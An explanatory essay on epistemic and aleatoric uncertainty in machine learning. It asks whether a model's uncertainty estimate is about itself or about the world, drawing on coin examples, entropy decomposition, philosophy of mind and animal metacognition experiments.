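# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty, and Whether a Model's Uncertainty Is About Itself

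## Two kinds of uncertainty, and what "model uncertainty" can mean

Many machine-learning systems attach probabilities to their predictions, such as a 70% chance of rain or a 2% chance that a scan shows a tumour. Researchers commonly divide the uncertainty in such a prediction into two parts. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty to chance or noise in how outcomes arise, and it remains even for someone who knows the true probability of every outcome. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to the predictor's limited knowledge of those probabilities. The names come from the Latin *alea* (dice) and the Greek *episteme* (knowledge).

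Epistemic uncertainty is also called "model uncertainty", which is an ambiguous term. It could refer to a claim about the model, or to a claim about the world that a model makes from little evidence. People who build these systems can mostly ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what would make such an estimate right or wrong, or whether a program that produces one has in any sense assessed itself.

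### Two coins with the same forecast

A forecaster who knows that a coin is fair gives a 50% probability of heads. Now suppose the forecaster draws a coin without looking from a box of two trick coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. The forecast is again 50%, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) contains a textbook version of the second case, in which nobody knows which of two coins with different biases is in use.

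The odds on a single toss are the same in both cases. A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would not distinguish them either, because over many fresh draws from the box, half of the first tosses come up heads. The difference appears when the forecaster sees one toss and predicts the next. If the fair coin lands heads, the forecast stays at 50%. If the trick coin lands heads, it is now nine times as likely to be the heads-biased coin as the other one, and the forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A second head raises it to 89%. With more heads it approaches 90% but goes no higher, since even a forecaster who is sure of holding the heads-biased coin will be wrong one time in ten. The tosses remove the epistemic uncertainty about which coin was drawn, leaving the aleatoric uncertainty about how it will land.

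Hüllermeier and Waegeman's widely used survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), uses the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as an example of purely epistemic uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili may well put the odds at fifty-fifty, as for a fair coin, but looking the word up in a dictionary removes all the uncertainty.

To distinguish these cases, a predictor needs more than one number. A first-order prediction is a single probability distribution over outcomes, such as 50% heads and 50% tails. A second-order prediction is a distribution over first-order predictions. For the fair coin, it puts all its weight on "50% heads", while for the trick coin it puts half on "90% heads" and half on "10% heads". Averaging a second-order prediction gives a first-order one, which is 50% heads for both coins. *Quantifying Aleatoric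 and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) uses the second-order distribution to represent the learner's epistemic state. The more tightly the distribution clusters, the more certain the learner is of the true outcome probabilities.

Second-order predictions can come from several places. A Bayesian learner starts with probabilities for its hypotheses and revises them as data arrive. The revised probabilities, called the posterior, supply the weights. An ensemble is cruder. Engineers train several models separately on the same task and treat the disagreement among them as epistemic uncertainty. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the members to a group of doctors. The doctors may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may give confident diagnoses that contradict one another. The average of their opinions can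 be the same in both cases, but a patient would have good reason to act differently.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the two parts starts from entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* ln *p*, in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. A certain outcome has entropy 0 and a fair coin has ln 2, or 0.693, the most that any two-way outcome can have. Write *Y* for the outcome and Θ for the hypothesis about its probabilities (here, which coin it is). Then

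H(*Y*) = H(*Y* | Θ) + I(*Y*; Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. H(*Y* | Θ) is the average entropy of the individual hypotheses' predictions, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. It is the uncertainty one would expect to have left after learning which hypothesis is true, and researchers read it as aleatoric. The remainder, I(*Y*; Θ), is the mutual information between outcome and hypothesis, and researchers read it as epistemic.

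Both coins have a total uncertainty of 0.693, since both forecasts are 50%. The fair coin has only one candidate prediction, whose entropy is also 0.693, so all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. The trick coin has two candidates, each with an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325. Their average is also 0.325, which leaves a remainder of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the same expression for a hidden fair bit that tilts a label one way or the other, and a 10% error rate gives the same 0.368.

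The same figure can be calculated from the forecaster's uncertainty about which coin it is. Before any toss, the two coins are equally likely, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. After one toss, the odds are 9 to 1 whichever way it fell, and the entropy drops to 0.325 nats. The forecaster therefore gains 0.368 nats of information about the coin from one toss, the same amount that knowing the coin would give about a toss. The two amounts are equal because mutual information is symmetric, which means that mutual information alone cannot settle what an uncertainty is about.

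Two more coins show how the measure behaves. The first has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The second is equally likely to have any bias from 0 to 100%.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| It lands heads 90% or 10% of the time | 50% | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| It has two heads or two tails | 50% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
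| It could have any bias | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The last row looks odd because a forecaster who has no idea of the bias gets a lower epistemic score than one who has narrowed it to two values. Wimmer and colleagues object that a flat distribution, which conventionally represents complete ignorance, should score highest. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a survey of rival definitions on a machine-learning conference's site, uses the coin with two heads or two tails to show how much the definitions can differ. Under mutual information, the coin's epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be. If epistemic uncertainty instead depends on how many hypotheses remain, it is close to zero, because only two are left. The measure in the table is best taken as showing only how much the remaining hypotheses differ in their predictions of the next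 outcome, and two opposite extremes differ more than a smooth spread does.

The aleatoric column should be read with similar caution, because its values are averages over what the forecaster considers possible. The coin with unknown bias has a value of 0.500, but its true aleatoric uncertainty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the aleatoric term is the learner's current best guess at the noise in the world, and that its relation to the actual noise is unclear while any epistemic uncertainty remains. This problem does not arise with the 90/10 coin, because both candidates are equally noisy.

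### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is much older than machine learning. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace it to the study of probability and cite Ian Hacking's 1975 history of the field, which describes how "probability" came to mean both frequencies in the world and degrees of belief. Engineers and risk analysts then put the distinction to practical use. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats it as well established in both fields, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) cites discussions of it among statisticians and engineers from 1996 on. Someone assessing a dam, for example, wants to separate the year-to-year variation in floods from ignorance about the strength of the concrete,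 because a core sample helps only with the concrete.

A few machine-learning papers had used the terms before 2016, but Bickford Smith and colleagues link the terms' rise to work by Yarin Gal and coauthors in 2016 and 2017. The best known of these papers is Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Kendall and Gal had in mind a fatal crash in May 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They built networks that label every pixel of a street scene, or estimate its depth, and report both kinds of uncertainty for each pixel. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and in the distance. Epistemic uncertainty was higher on pixels that were hard to interpret, including those of a footpath that the network failed to identify. They described epistemic uncertainty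 as the kind that enough data can explain away. Young says this is the most cited definition in the field, but argues that it is false.

According to the ICLR Blogposts survey, by 2024 a new preprint with the terms "epistemic uncertainty" and "aleatoric uncertainty" in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day. Researchers still disagree about what the terms mean. Bickford Smith and colleagues list definitions of epistemic uncertainty based on information, variance and the density of the training data, and they complain that authors repeatedly conflate a model's predictions with the process that generated its data.

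### Whose uncertainty, from what cause, about what

"Model uncertainty" runs together three questions. Whose uncertainty is it? What causes it? And what is it about?

An uncertainty can belong to someone, and even arise from that person's shortcomings, without being about that person. This is easy to see outside machine learning. A newly qualified doctor looks at a rash and cannot tell whether it is measles. The doctor is uncertain because of inexperience, but the uncertainty is about the rash. Conversely, a patient waiting for a blood test result is uncertain about their own body, and the cause may be a late courier.

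A state is world-directed if it is about things outside the system that has it, and self-directed if it is about the system's own states, knowledge or performance. The young doctor may well have a self-directed thought, such as "I am not good at rashes yet", alongside the world-directed one. The two often occur together, which is one reason it is hard to say which of them a number in a computer corresponds to.

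Writers move easily between the questions. Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as "our ignorance about which model generated our collected data". In that wording, the uncertainty belongs to the researchers and concerns whatever lies behind the data. Later in the same paper, they call it "a property of the model and not of the data". This may only mean that the model has the uncertainty, but it is easily read as saying that the uncertainty is about the model. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also describes epistemic uncertainty both ways, as a lack of knowledge about the process that drives a phenomenon and as something that "concerns the model itself".

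An appendix to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) contains the clearest example of this slip. The reader has tossed a new coin a handful of times and does not know whether it is fair. The appendix says that the reader's uncertainty concerns their own "belief" about the bias rather than the toss. Its next sentence says that someone who had tossed the coin a thousand times would be far more certain about the *bias*, which is a different subject from the belief. The forecaster with the trick coin can be certain of their own belief, which is fifty-fifty between two coins, and still be uncertain about the coin.

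*JUCAL* defines epistemic uncertainty as the model's lack of knowledge about the data-generating process, typically because it had few training examples. The data-generating process is whatever in the world produces the inputs and their outcomes. This definition distinguishes what has the uncertainty (the model), what causes it (typically a shortage of examples), and what it is about (the world), though each of these answers is open to dispute.

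An argument that a machine is self-aware needs the uncertainty to be both the system's own and about the system, so it matters whose uncertainty it is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that epistemic uncertainty refers to the state of "the agent or decision maker", and that in machine learning the agent is a learning algorithm. Kendall and Gal's "our" refers to the people who use it. If the uncertainty belongs to the users, it could be entirely about the network and still not be self-directed, just as a driver's doubts about the brakes are not the car's doubts about itself. The word "epistemic" gives little help in deciding whose uncertainty it is. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) remarks that all uncertainty is epistemic in the philosophical sense, and that seems right, because even a fair coin's 0.693 nats are somebody's uncertainty, and they vanish for anyone who has seen how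 the coin landed.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) distinguishes four causes of model uncertainty. The random starting point and other chance features of training may have left the network short of the best fit. The dataset may be too small or unrepresentative by chance. The family of functions that the designers chose may not contain the truth. Or users may be applying the network to conditions that differ from those of its training. The first cause lies in the network, the second in the data, the third in the designers' choices, and the fourth in where the network is used. It would be strange if what the uncertainty is about also changed from one cause to the next.

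Haußmann and colleagues recommend that authors state an uncertainty's object, source and nature, which is close to the separation made here. But by "object" they mean either an inferred quantity, such as a model's parameters, or a future observation. This leaves a question open, because a parameter can be two very different things.

### Two things called "the model"

Physicists and machine-learning researchers usually mean different things by "model" and "parameter". Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's standard reference review, consider this difference more important than the groups' different vocabularies for error. When physicists say "the model", they usually mean the theory, or the simulation that encodes their understanding of particles and detectors, and a parameter may be the mass of the top quark. Machine-learning researchers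 usually mean the trained function, or the class of functions it came from. For them, a parameter is more likely to be one of several million weights in a neural network, the numbers adjusted during training. Duarte and colleagues attribute the difference to the subject matter. Someone who trains a network to tell cats from dogs has little insight into the process that produces pictures of cats and dogs, so they have no theory to be uncertain about, and their uncertainty is about the network's parameters instead.

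"Model uncertainty" can then mean two quite different things. For physicists, it usually means uncertainty about which hypothesis is true of nature. *Interpretable Uncertainty Quantification in AI for HEP* (2022) says that in high-energy physics the phrase often means a lack of knowledge in the physics models, which only further measurements can remedy. The other meaning is uncertainty to do with a piece of software, and physicists sometimes use this one too. In *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a measurement with the ATLAS detector at CERN, epistemic uncertainty "arises from limitations of the machine learning model itself", for example a network's failure to generalise beyond its training data. Strictly, this describes a cause of the uncertainty. Experimenters have good reason to worry about such limitations. A poor network that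 sorts particle jets is still of some use, but when a network's output goes straight into the statistical analysis, its faults can distort the result.

Within machine learning, "model" also has more than one meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve "model uncertainty" for doubt about the choice of hypothesis space, such as whether to fit straight lines or something more flexible. They call doubt about how good a single hypothesis is "approximation uncertainty", and warn in a footnote that other authors call a single hypothesis a model.

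The trick coin shows why this distinction matters. A short program could do the forecaster's job by storing two hypotheses, "90% heads" and "10% heads", each with a weight of one half, and updating the weights after every toss. Each hypothesis is a model in the physicist's sense, a claim about a piece of metal, and the 0.368 nats measure how far apart their predictions are for the next toss. The program is a model in the other sense, and we can be uncertain about it too. For example, its arithmetic might have a bug, or the box might not have held the coins its author thought it did. The program doesn't calculate how likely either of these problems is.

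The two senses are harder to distinguish for a neural network, which is where the serious disagreement begins. A setting of the weights is a possible state of a machine, but it also defines a function, and so is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on inputs. When a Bayesian method assigns probabilities to settings of the weights, the result can be described as uncertainty about the network or as uncertainty about the world, expressed in the network's terms, and the mathematics is the same either way.

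### Information, representation and self-awareness

If an ensemble's members disagree most where training examples were scarce, their disagreement carries information about the ensemble's own training history, and perhaps about where it will make mistakes. But these correlations may not be enough to show that an epistemic uncertainty estimate based on the disagreement is about the ensemble itself.

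A state can carry information about something without representing it. The rings of a tree carry information about its age because one forms each year, but they don't represent its age. Nothing in the tree uses the rings to determine how old it is, and if no ring forms one year, the tree has made no error, though a botanist who counts the rings may make one. Philosophers of mind generally require something like this for representation: the state must have a job within a system that uses it, and there must be conditions under which it is wrong. Carrying information requires much less, and a single state can carry information about many things. The reading on a bathroom scale carries information about both the person's weight and the stiffness of the scale's spring. But it represents the person's weight, so if the spring has gone slack, the reading is wrong about the person rather than a correct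 report about the spring.

A correlation between an uncertainty estimate and the state of the network that produced it is compatible with either reading, as was the symmetry of mutual information. Self-directed content in the full sense would require metarepresentation, a representation whose content includes another representation. An example is "I am unsure whether it is raining", whereas "it may be raining" mentions only the weather. A weaker possibility is procedural monitoring, in which a system responds to cues from its own processing without representing that processing as such, much as a reader slows down at a difficult sentence without thinking about reading.

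*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) presents uncertainty quantification as the effort to build systems that "know what they don't know" and can recognise their limits, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman write of neural networks' limited awareness of their own competence. Taken literally, such language credits a machine with knowledge about itself. Suppose that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is about the system's own knowledge, and that having a state with that content is enough for a minimal kind of self-awareness. Then the coin program has it, though the program needs only two stored hypotheses, two weights and a logarithm. Most people will think this sets the bar for self-awareness too low. They have to deny either that the estimate is about the system or that a state about oneself is enough for self-awareness. Someone who keeps both premises has to accept that a very thin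 sort of self-awareness is common among quite simple programs, and then say what, if anything, is interesting about having it.

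## The view that epistemic uncertainty is about the world

The coin program is uncertain because it has seen few tosses, but we can avoid calling it self-aware by saying that its uncertainty is about the coin rather than itself. On this view, epistemic uncertainty in learning systems generally is ordinary uncertainty about the world, like the young doctor's uncertainty about the rash. The best arguments for the view come from statistics and the philosophy of mind, and psychologists have argued over a version of the same question about monkeys for decades.

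### A parameter as a claim about what produced the data

A Bayesian learner revises its beliefs with the formula

p(θ | *D*) ∝ p(*D* | θ) p(θ)

Here *D* is the data and θ is a parameter, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The prior, p(θ), is how probable the learner thought each value was before seeing the data, and the posterior, p(θ | *D*), is how probable the learner thinks each value is afterward. The likelihood, p(*D* | θ), is the probability of getting these data if θ were the true value. This makes sense only if θ describes something that could have produced the data. The coin, not the forecaster, produced the tosses, so θ has to be a hypothesis about the coin, or about the coin and how people toss it, and the posterior spreads belief over these hypotheses.

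Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking every possible value of a coin's chance of heads is equally likely, and then sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. The posterior has a mean of 67% and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. The spread is much smaller, but both posteriors are about the same coin. The claim that its chance of heads lies between 54% and 80% is true or false because of the coin, however the forecaster arrived at it.

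A second-order prediction can be read in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to a 90% and a 10% chance of rain. The reason may be that a front is approaching and will either cross the town overnight, making rain 90% likely, or pass to the north, making it 10% likely. The forecaster's equal odds on the two chances are then equal odds on where the front will go, though they sound like a description of the forecaster's state of mind.

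The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that there are no chances in the world to be uncertain about, which seems to leave a second-order prediction with nothing outside the forecaster to be about. But a theorem he proved in the 1930s supplies a substitute. Suppose a forecaster thinks the order of a coin's tosses is irrelevant, so that in runs of any length, two sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. The forecaster's beliefs then have exactly the mathematical form of a spread of belief over the long-run share of heads. That share is a fact about what the coin would do, and a sceptic about chance can accept it. The substitute is less convincing for a one-off event, such as tomorrow's rain, because it is unclear which long run to consider.

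This reading fits Heiss and colleagues' definition of epistemic uncertainty as "the model's lack of knowledge about the data-generating process". It can also cover neural networks, because a posterior over the weights can represent uncertainty about how, for example, a diagnosis depends on a scan. However, individual weights don't correspond to anything in the world, which is a real difficulty for this reading.

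### Looking at the weather to decide how sure to be

The British philosopher Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (published posthumously in 1982) that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about armies and alliances, just as you would if asked whether there will be one. The question is about your state of mind, but you don't search your mind for the belief. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, since you look through the question about the mind to the question about the world.

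Evans was writing about belief, but his point extends easily to degrees of confidence. To settle how sure to be of rain, a person looks at the clouds and the forecast. The point also extends, less obviously, to second-order predictions. Suppose a forecaster who has just moved to a mountain town has three days of records and is asked for the chance of rain on a June day. The forecaster can answer by considering which chances of rain would fit the records, without needing a thought about themselves such as "I am new here and should be careful". A great many chances would fit, and the breadth of the answer comes from the records and from what the forecaster already knows about mountains.

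The coin program works this way. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the odds that it has the heads-biased coin are 9^(*h* − *t*) to 1. After two heads and no tails, they are 81 to 1. The program can calculate its weights, its forecast and its epistemic uncertainty from *h* − *t* alone, and nothing in the calculation represents the program itself.

The transparency argument is limited because it concerns how people reach an answer and doesn't settle what the answer is about. "I think there will be a war" is a claim about the speaker, even if the speaker made it by thinking about armies, and Evans himself was trying to explain how people know their own beliefs. So the argument can't rule out that the process ends in a self-directed state. It does show that a system can reach the right degree of confidence without such a state, and that going from "it will probably rain" to "I am fairly sure that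 it will rain" takes a further step. Anyone who thinks an uncertainty estimate is self-directed should be able to show where the system takes that step.

### Monkeys that decline to answer

Animals raise the same problem because they can behave as if they were unsure but can't say so. Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking "metacognition". In *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote (2009) report that the philosopher Peter Carruthers contrasts "world-directed" explanations of animals' apparent uncertainty with "self-directed" ones.

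The research began with a dolphin that learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009, *Animal Metacognition*). A third response replaced the trial with an easier one. The dolphin used this response most for tones about an eighth of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, where it could barely hear the difference. It also hesitated and wavered on its way to the paddles on these trials.

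Psychologists then adapted the task for macaques. A monkey sees, for example, two lines and has to choose the longer. A correct choice brings a reward and a wrong one a time-out. The monkey can also choose a third symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques choose this symbol more often as the lines become harder to tell apart. In one version, monkeys judged whether two boxes of dots were equally dense, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of humans. Many researchers concluded that macaques are aware of their own uncertainty.

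*Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) argues that degrees of belief and an appraisal of risk are enough to explain why a monkey opts out of a hard trial. A monkey that sees two nearly equal lines has only a weak belief that the left one is longer. It imagines choosing the left line, anticipates a probable time-out, and the choice feels bad. Choosing the right line feels no better. Opting out leads to neither a reward nor a time-out, so it feels better than both, and the monkey opts out. The monkey's uncertainty causes it to opt out, but its beliefs are about lines and time-outs, and it doesn't need to represent the fact that it is uncertain.

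People who do the task often say that they opted out because they felt unsure, and researchers have cited these reports as evidence for the metacognitive reading. Carruthers and Williams reply that people constantly explain behaviour by attributing states of mind, so they will explain their own behaviour the same way when asked. The explanation is correct, because they were unsure, but it does not follow that they noticed this at the time or that noticing it affected their choice.

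Carruthers and Williams also distinguish monitoring what a mental state represents from representing the state itself. In their example, one part of the human attentional system continually checks sights and memories that a person is not attending to, and brings forward any that seem relevant, such as the sight of a car approaching from the side. It responds to a perception, but it selects that perception because the car is relevant, and nobody concludes that it has thoughts about perceptions. By the same reasoning, a mechanism can respond to the strength of a belief about two lines without having any thoughts about beliefs.

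In *Two Concepts of Metacognition* (2014), Carruthers treats memory tests similarly. Some monkeys decline a test when they have forgotten the picture they need to recognise. A person using this strategy would say, "If I could remember the picture, I took the test." But a monkey could follow a rule that refers only to the screen, such as "take the test if *this* was on the screen earlier", with a remembered image in place of "this". If no image comes to mind, the rule gives the monkey no reason to take the test.

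The same goes for looking for information, which is also a main use of epistemic uncertainty estimates in machine learning. If someone has hidden food in one of two places, a monkey that does not know which one will check before it chooses. Carruthers and Williams treat curiosity as a state whose content is a question, such as "where is the food?", rather than as the monkey knowing it is ignorant and wanting to know more. The question is about food and places, not the monkey's knowledge. The coin program could likewise request another toss whenever the toss is likely to settle which coin it has.

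An early test used capuchin monkeys, which did not opt out adaptively in the standard task. *Metacognition is Prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009), a reply to Carruthers, cites this as evidence against a world-directed explanation. The capuchins easily learned to use a "middle" response for boxes of medium density, but they almost never opted out, even though they had the history of rewards needed to learn to do so. Couchman and colleagues inferred that opting out takes something beyond beliefs about the boxes.

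Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins might simply mind risk less. With two options, a blind guess succeeds 50% of the time, which may be good enough for a capuchin. Michael Beran and colleagues later gave capuchins six options, so that a blind guess succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the animals began to opt out adaptively. This result greatly weakens the capuchin argument against Carruthers. It is weaker as support for his view, because an animal that was fully aware of its own uncertainty but didn't mind a fifty-fifty bet would have behaved the same way.

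### Comparing opting out with stated confidence

People can be tested more directly, because they can both opt out and say how confident they are. If opting out depends on awareness of one's own uncertainty, people who opt out at the right moments should also be good at judging their own confidence. Carruthers' theory is that people know their own minds through the same faculty they use to interpret other people's, and autistic people tend to find such interpretation harder. Carruthers had therefore predicted that autistic people would be worse than others at judging their own confidence but no worse at opting out.

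In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested 21 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults. Participants had three seconds to click on the longer of two lines, or on the patch with more dots. They won 10p for a right answer and lost 10p for a wrong one, and they could click on a red arrow to skip the trial at no cost. In a separate task without the arrow, they made the same kind of choice and then answered "Are you confident?".

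Both groups skipped harder trials than the ones they attempted, and they did not differ significantly in how well they did so. The autistic participants' confidence judgements were about two-thirds of a standard deviation less accurate. Across all participants, the correlation between skill at opting out and accuracy of stated confidence was 0.12, not significantly different from zero. Scores on tests of interpreting other people's minds accounted for 14% of the variation in the accuracy of confidence judgements and less than 1% of the variation in opting out. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, a later study by Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found the same difference between the tasks in autistic children and adolescents.

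The results fit the prediction, but the lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 43 participants, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.4. That is as large as the 0.38 correlation between confidence accuracy and interpreting other minds, which the researchers treat as a sign of a shared faculty. People also rarely used the arrow. The autistic participants skipped about 6% of their 60 trials and the others about 13%, or roughly four and eight trials each, so the measure of how well they chose which trials to skip was probably noisy.

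The payments help to explain why people skipped so little. With two options, even a pure guess has an expected value of zero, the same as choosing the arrow to skip. Apart from the time limit, people had a reason to skip only if they disliked the gamble. Opting out in this task therefore depends partly on attitudes to risk, as Carruthers' account would suggest. But differences in those attitudes would weaken the correlation between opting out and stated confidence even if opting out were metacognitive.

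The difference between the groups is harder to explain away, since people with poorer access to their own confidence opted out about as well as anyone else. This suggests that opting out does not require accurate judgements about oneself. Nicholson and colleagues do not claim that macaques lack metacognition, or even that they manage without it in these tasks. People might also have two separate kinds of metacognition, one for acting and one for reporting. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge this possibility but see little reason to believe it.

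### What delayed feedback rules out

The psychologists who ran the monkey experiments worried mainly about a simpler explanation than Carruthers', in which the animals have just been conditioned. Crystal and Foote describe a model, devised by Smith's own group, of how this might work. In an experiment where an animal judges sounds as short or long, the "short" response is strongest for the shortest sound and weakens as the sounds get longer. The "long" response does the reverse. The opt-out response has the same low strength for every sound, because it has sometimes earned a reward. The simulated animal always gives the strongest response. For sounds near the middle of the range, opting out is stronger than either judgement, so the animal opts out of exactly the hardest trials without any estimate of uncertainty.

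Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) delayed feedback in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* to rule out explanations based on rewards. Monkeys judged whether boxes of dots were sparse or dense, and got no reward or time-out until they had finished a block of trials. They then received all the rewards for the block, followed by all the time-outs, so they could not tell which outcome came from which box. One of the two monkeys still skipped trials adaptively. It skipped boxes at two levels of density equally often, although when it did answer, it was right 95% of the time at the first level and only 24% at the second. If it had learned from punishment to avoid certain boxes, it should have skipped far more often at the second level.

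A follow-up, *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), found that monkeys still declined the hardest trials when they moved between quite different tasks with delayed and rearranged feedback. Its modest conclusion describes a decision process that "need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness".

Couchman and colleagues accept that world-directed strategies can explain some of the older findings, but argue that the delayed-feedback results refute Carruthers's account as well as conditioning accounts. They think that without feedback on each trial, monkeys have no basis for graded beliefs about the boxes, and that each animal instead opts out according to its own understanding of the task. But graded beliefs don't seem to require such feedback. A shopper can be unsure whether an unfamiliar fruit is ripe without ever having bitten into an unripe one. Similarly, a monkey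 that has learned what "sparse" and "dense" mean can be unsure which applies to a box in between. If it has drawn the line between them in the wrong place, its degree of belief will be mistaken and, without feedback, will stay that way. The experiments are strong evidence against conditioning, as Carruthers agrees, but they give little evidence against explaining the monkeys' behavior by their degrees of belief about the world.

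Couchman and colleagues have a better objection, which concerns a mechanism Carruthers proposed to explain how animals behave when a choice is close. If two plans are nearly equal in strength, the mechanism holds both back and prompts the animal to look for more information. Couchman and colleagues point out that such a mechanism assesses whether the results of other mental processes are good enough to act on. They say this is metacognition, which Carruthers has reintroduced under another name.

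Carruthers and Williams reply that a process can control another process from a higher level without being about it. Suppose the coin program's author adds the rule "bet only if one of the coins has a weight above 0.95". The rule uses the program's own weights, so in one sense it checks the program's state. But one can also state it as "bet only if this is almost certainly one coin rather than the other", which mentions only coins, and the program would place exactly the same bets. If the description in terms of coins already accounts for everything the rule does, there is little reason to add one in terms of the program itself.

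Brain research does not settle the matter either. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex impairs monkeys' confidence judgements but not their accuracy on the task itself. This suggests that monkeys have a separate mechanism for confidence. Carruthers can accept that, because appraising the risk of a choice is a different task from comparing two lines.

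There are also intermediate positions. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* attributes to Carruthers and Williams the view that apes monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort, but not cognitive states as such. A feeling of effort belongs to the animal, so this view comes closer to accepting procedural monitoring. Proust (2019) questions whether metacognition has to involve metarepresentation.

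### The same coin and a different learner

Anyone who holds that epistemic uncertainty is about the world has to explain why an estimate of it can change when only the learner changes. If one forecaster has seen ten tosses of a coin and another has seen a thousand, their epistemic uncertainty differs greatly even though the coin is the same.

The estimate can change without new data or any change in the data-generating process. Heiss and colleagues say that engineers can reduce epistemic uncertainty by building stronger assumptions into a model. For example, if they know that the outcome depends linearly on the inputs, confident predictions far from the training examples may be justified. They add that the disagreement within an ensemble depends on choices such as whether each member trains on all the data or on a different random sample of it.

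The natural reply is that a state can change and still be about the same thing. A blurred photograph of a house is still a photograph of the house, even though the lens caused the blur. In the same way, a broad posterior and a narrow one can both be about the coin.

This works well for the posterior but less well for the single number that researchers calculate from it and report as epistemic uncertainty. That number is more like a measurement of the blur. For the trick coin it is 0.368 nats, which reflects the gap between the program's two hypotheses and doesn't correspond to any property of the coin. It falls as the program learns, even though the coin stays the same. Defenders of the world-directed view therefore have to explain what the number is about, particularly when a program stores it and uses it to decide what to do.

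## The view that epistemic uncertainty is about the model's own ignorance

On one view, the 0.368 nats measure the coin program's own ignorance, and many machine-learning researchers write as if this were so. *SIPTA Summer School*, a set of lecture slides by Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), defines epistemic uncertainty by reference to "the epistemic state of the agent", much as Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey does. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* in one place describes this uncertainty as concerning the model itself. It also presents second-order predictions as a way for systems to "quantify their own ignorance", which it ties to the Socratic principle of knowing that you do not know.

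Phrases like these are weak evidence for this view, because a state can express ignorance without being about that ignorance. In the thesis's example, faces 1 and 2 of a die are hidden, so an observer who sees it land on a hidden face knows only that the result is a 1 or a 2. The thesis's method lets the observer put weight on that pair without dividing it between the two numbers. The undivided weight expresses the observer's ignorance, but it is only about the faces of the die.

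### A fixed world and a changing estimate

The simplest argument for the view is that, as in the coin example, the estimate changes with the learner while the world stays the same. A learner that knew the true outcome probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that epistemic uncertainty is a fact about the learner.

A method called Gaussian process regression, which estimates a quantity that varies smoothly from place to place, makes the argument more persuasive. Suppose that temperatures across a valley vary around a known average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and that a thermometer has a random error of 1 degree. After one reading, the epistemic variance of the temperature at some other spot is

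16 − (16*r*)² / (16 + 1)

where *r* is the correlation between the temperatures at the two spots. Where the thermometer stands, *r* is 1 and the standard deviation falls from 4 degrees to 1.0. At a spot with a correlation of 0.6 it falls only to 3.3, and where there is no correlation it stays at 4.

The formula does not use the temperature that the thermometer showed, so the answer is 3.3 degrees whether the reading was 5 degrees or 35. The answer depends only on where the learner has measured, how good its instrument is and what it assumes about valleys. Since it does not depend on how warm the valley turned out to be, one may wonder how it can be about the valley.

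The usual reply is that every belief depends on its holder but need not be about its holder. The learner's best guess at the temperature of the second spot also changes with its data. If dependence on the learner were enough, a guess of 12 degrees would be about the learner, and no prediction would be about the world. The point about a learner that knows everything has the same flaw. Such a learner would also have no false beliefs, but false beliefs can still be about the world, as when someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken about Australia.

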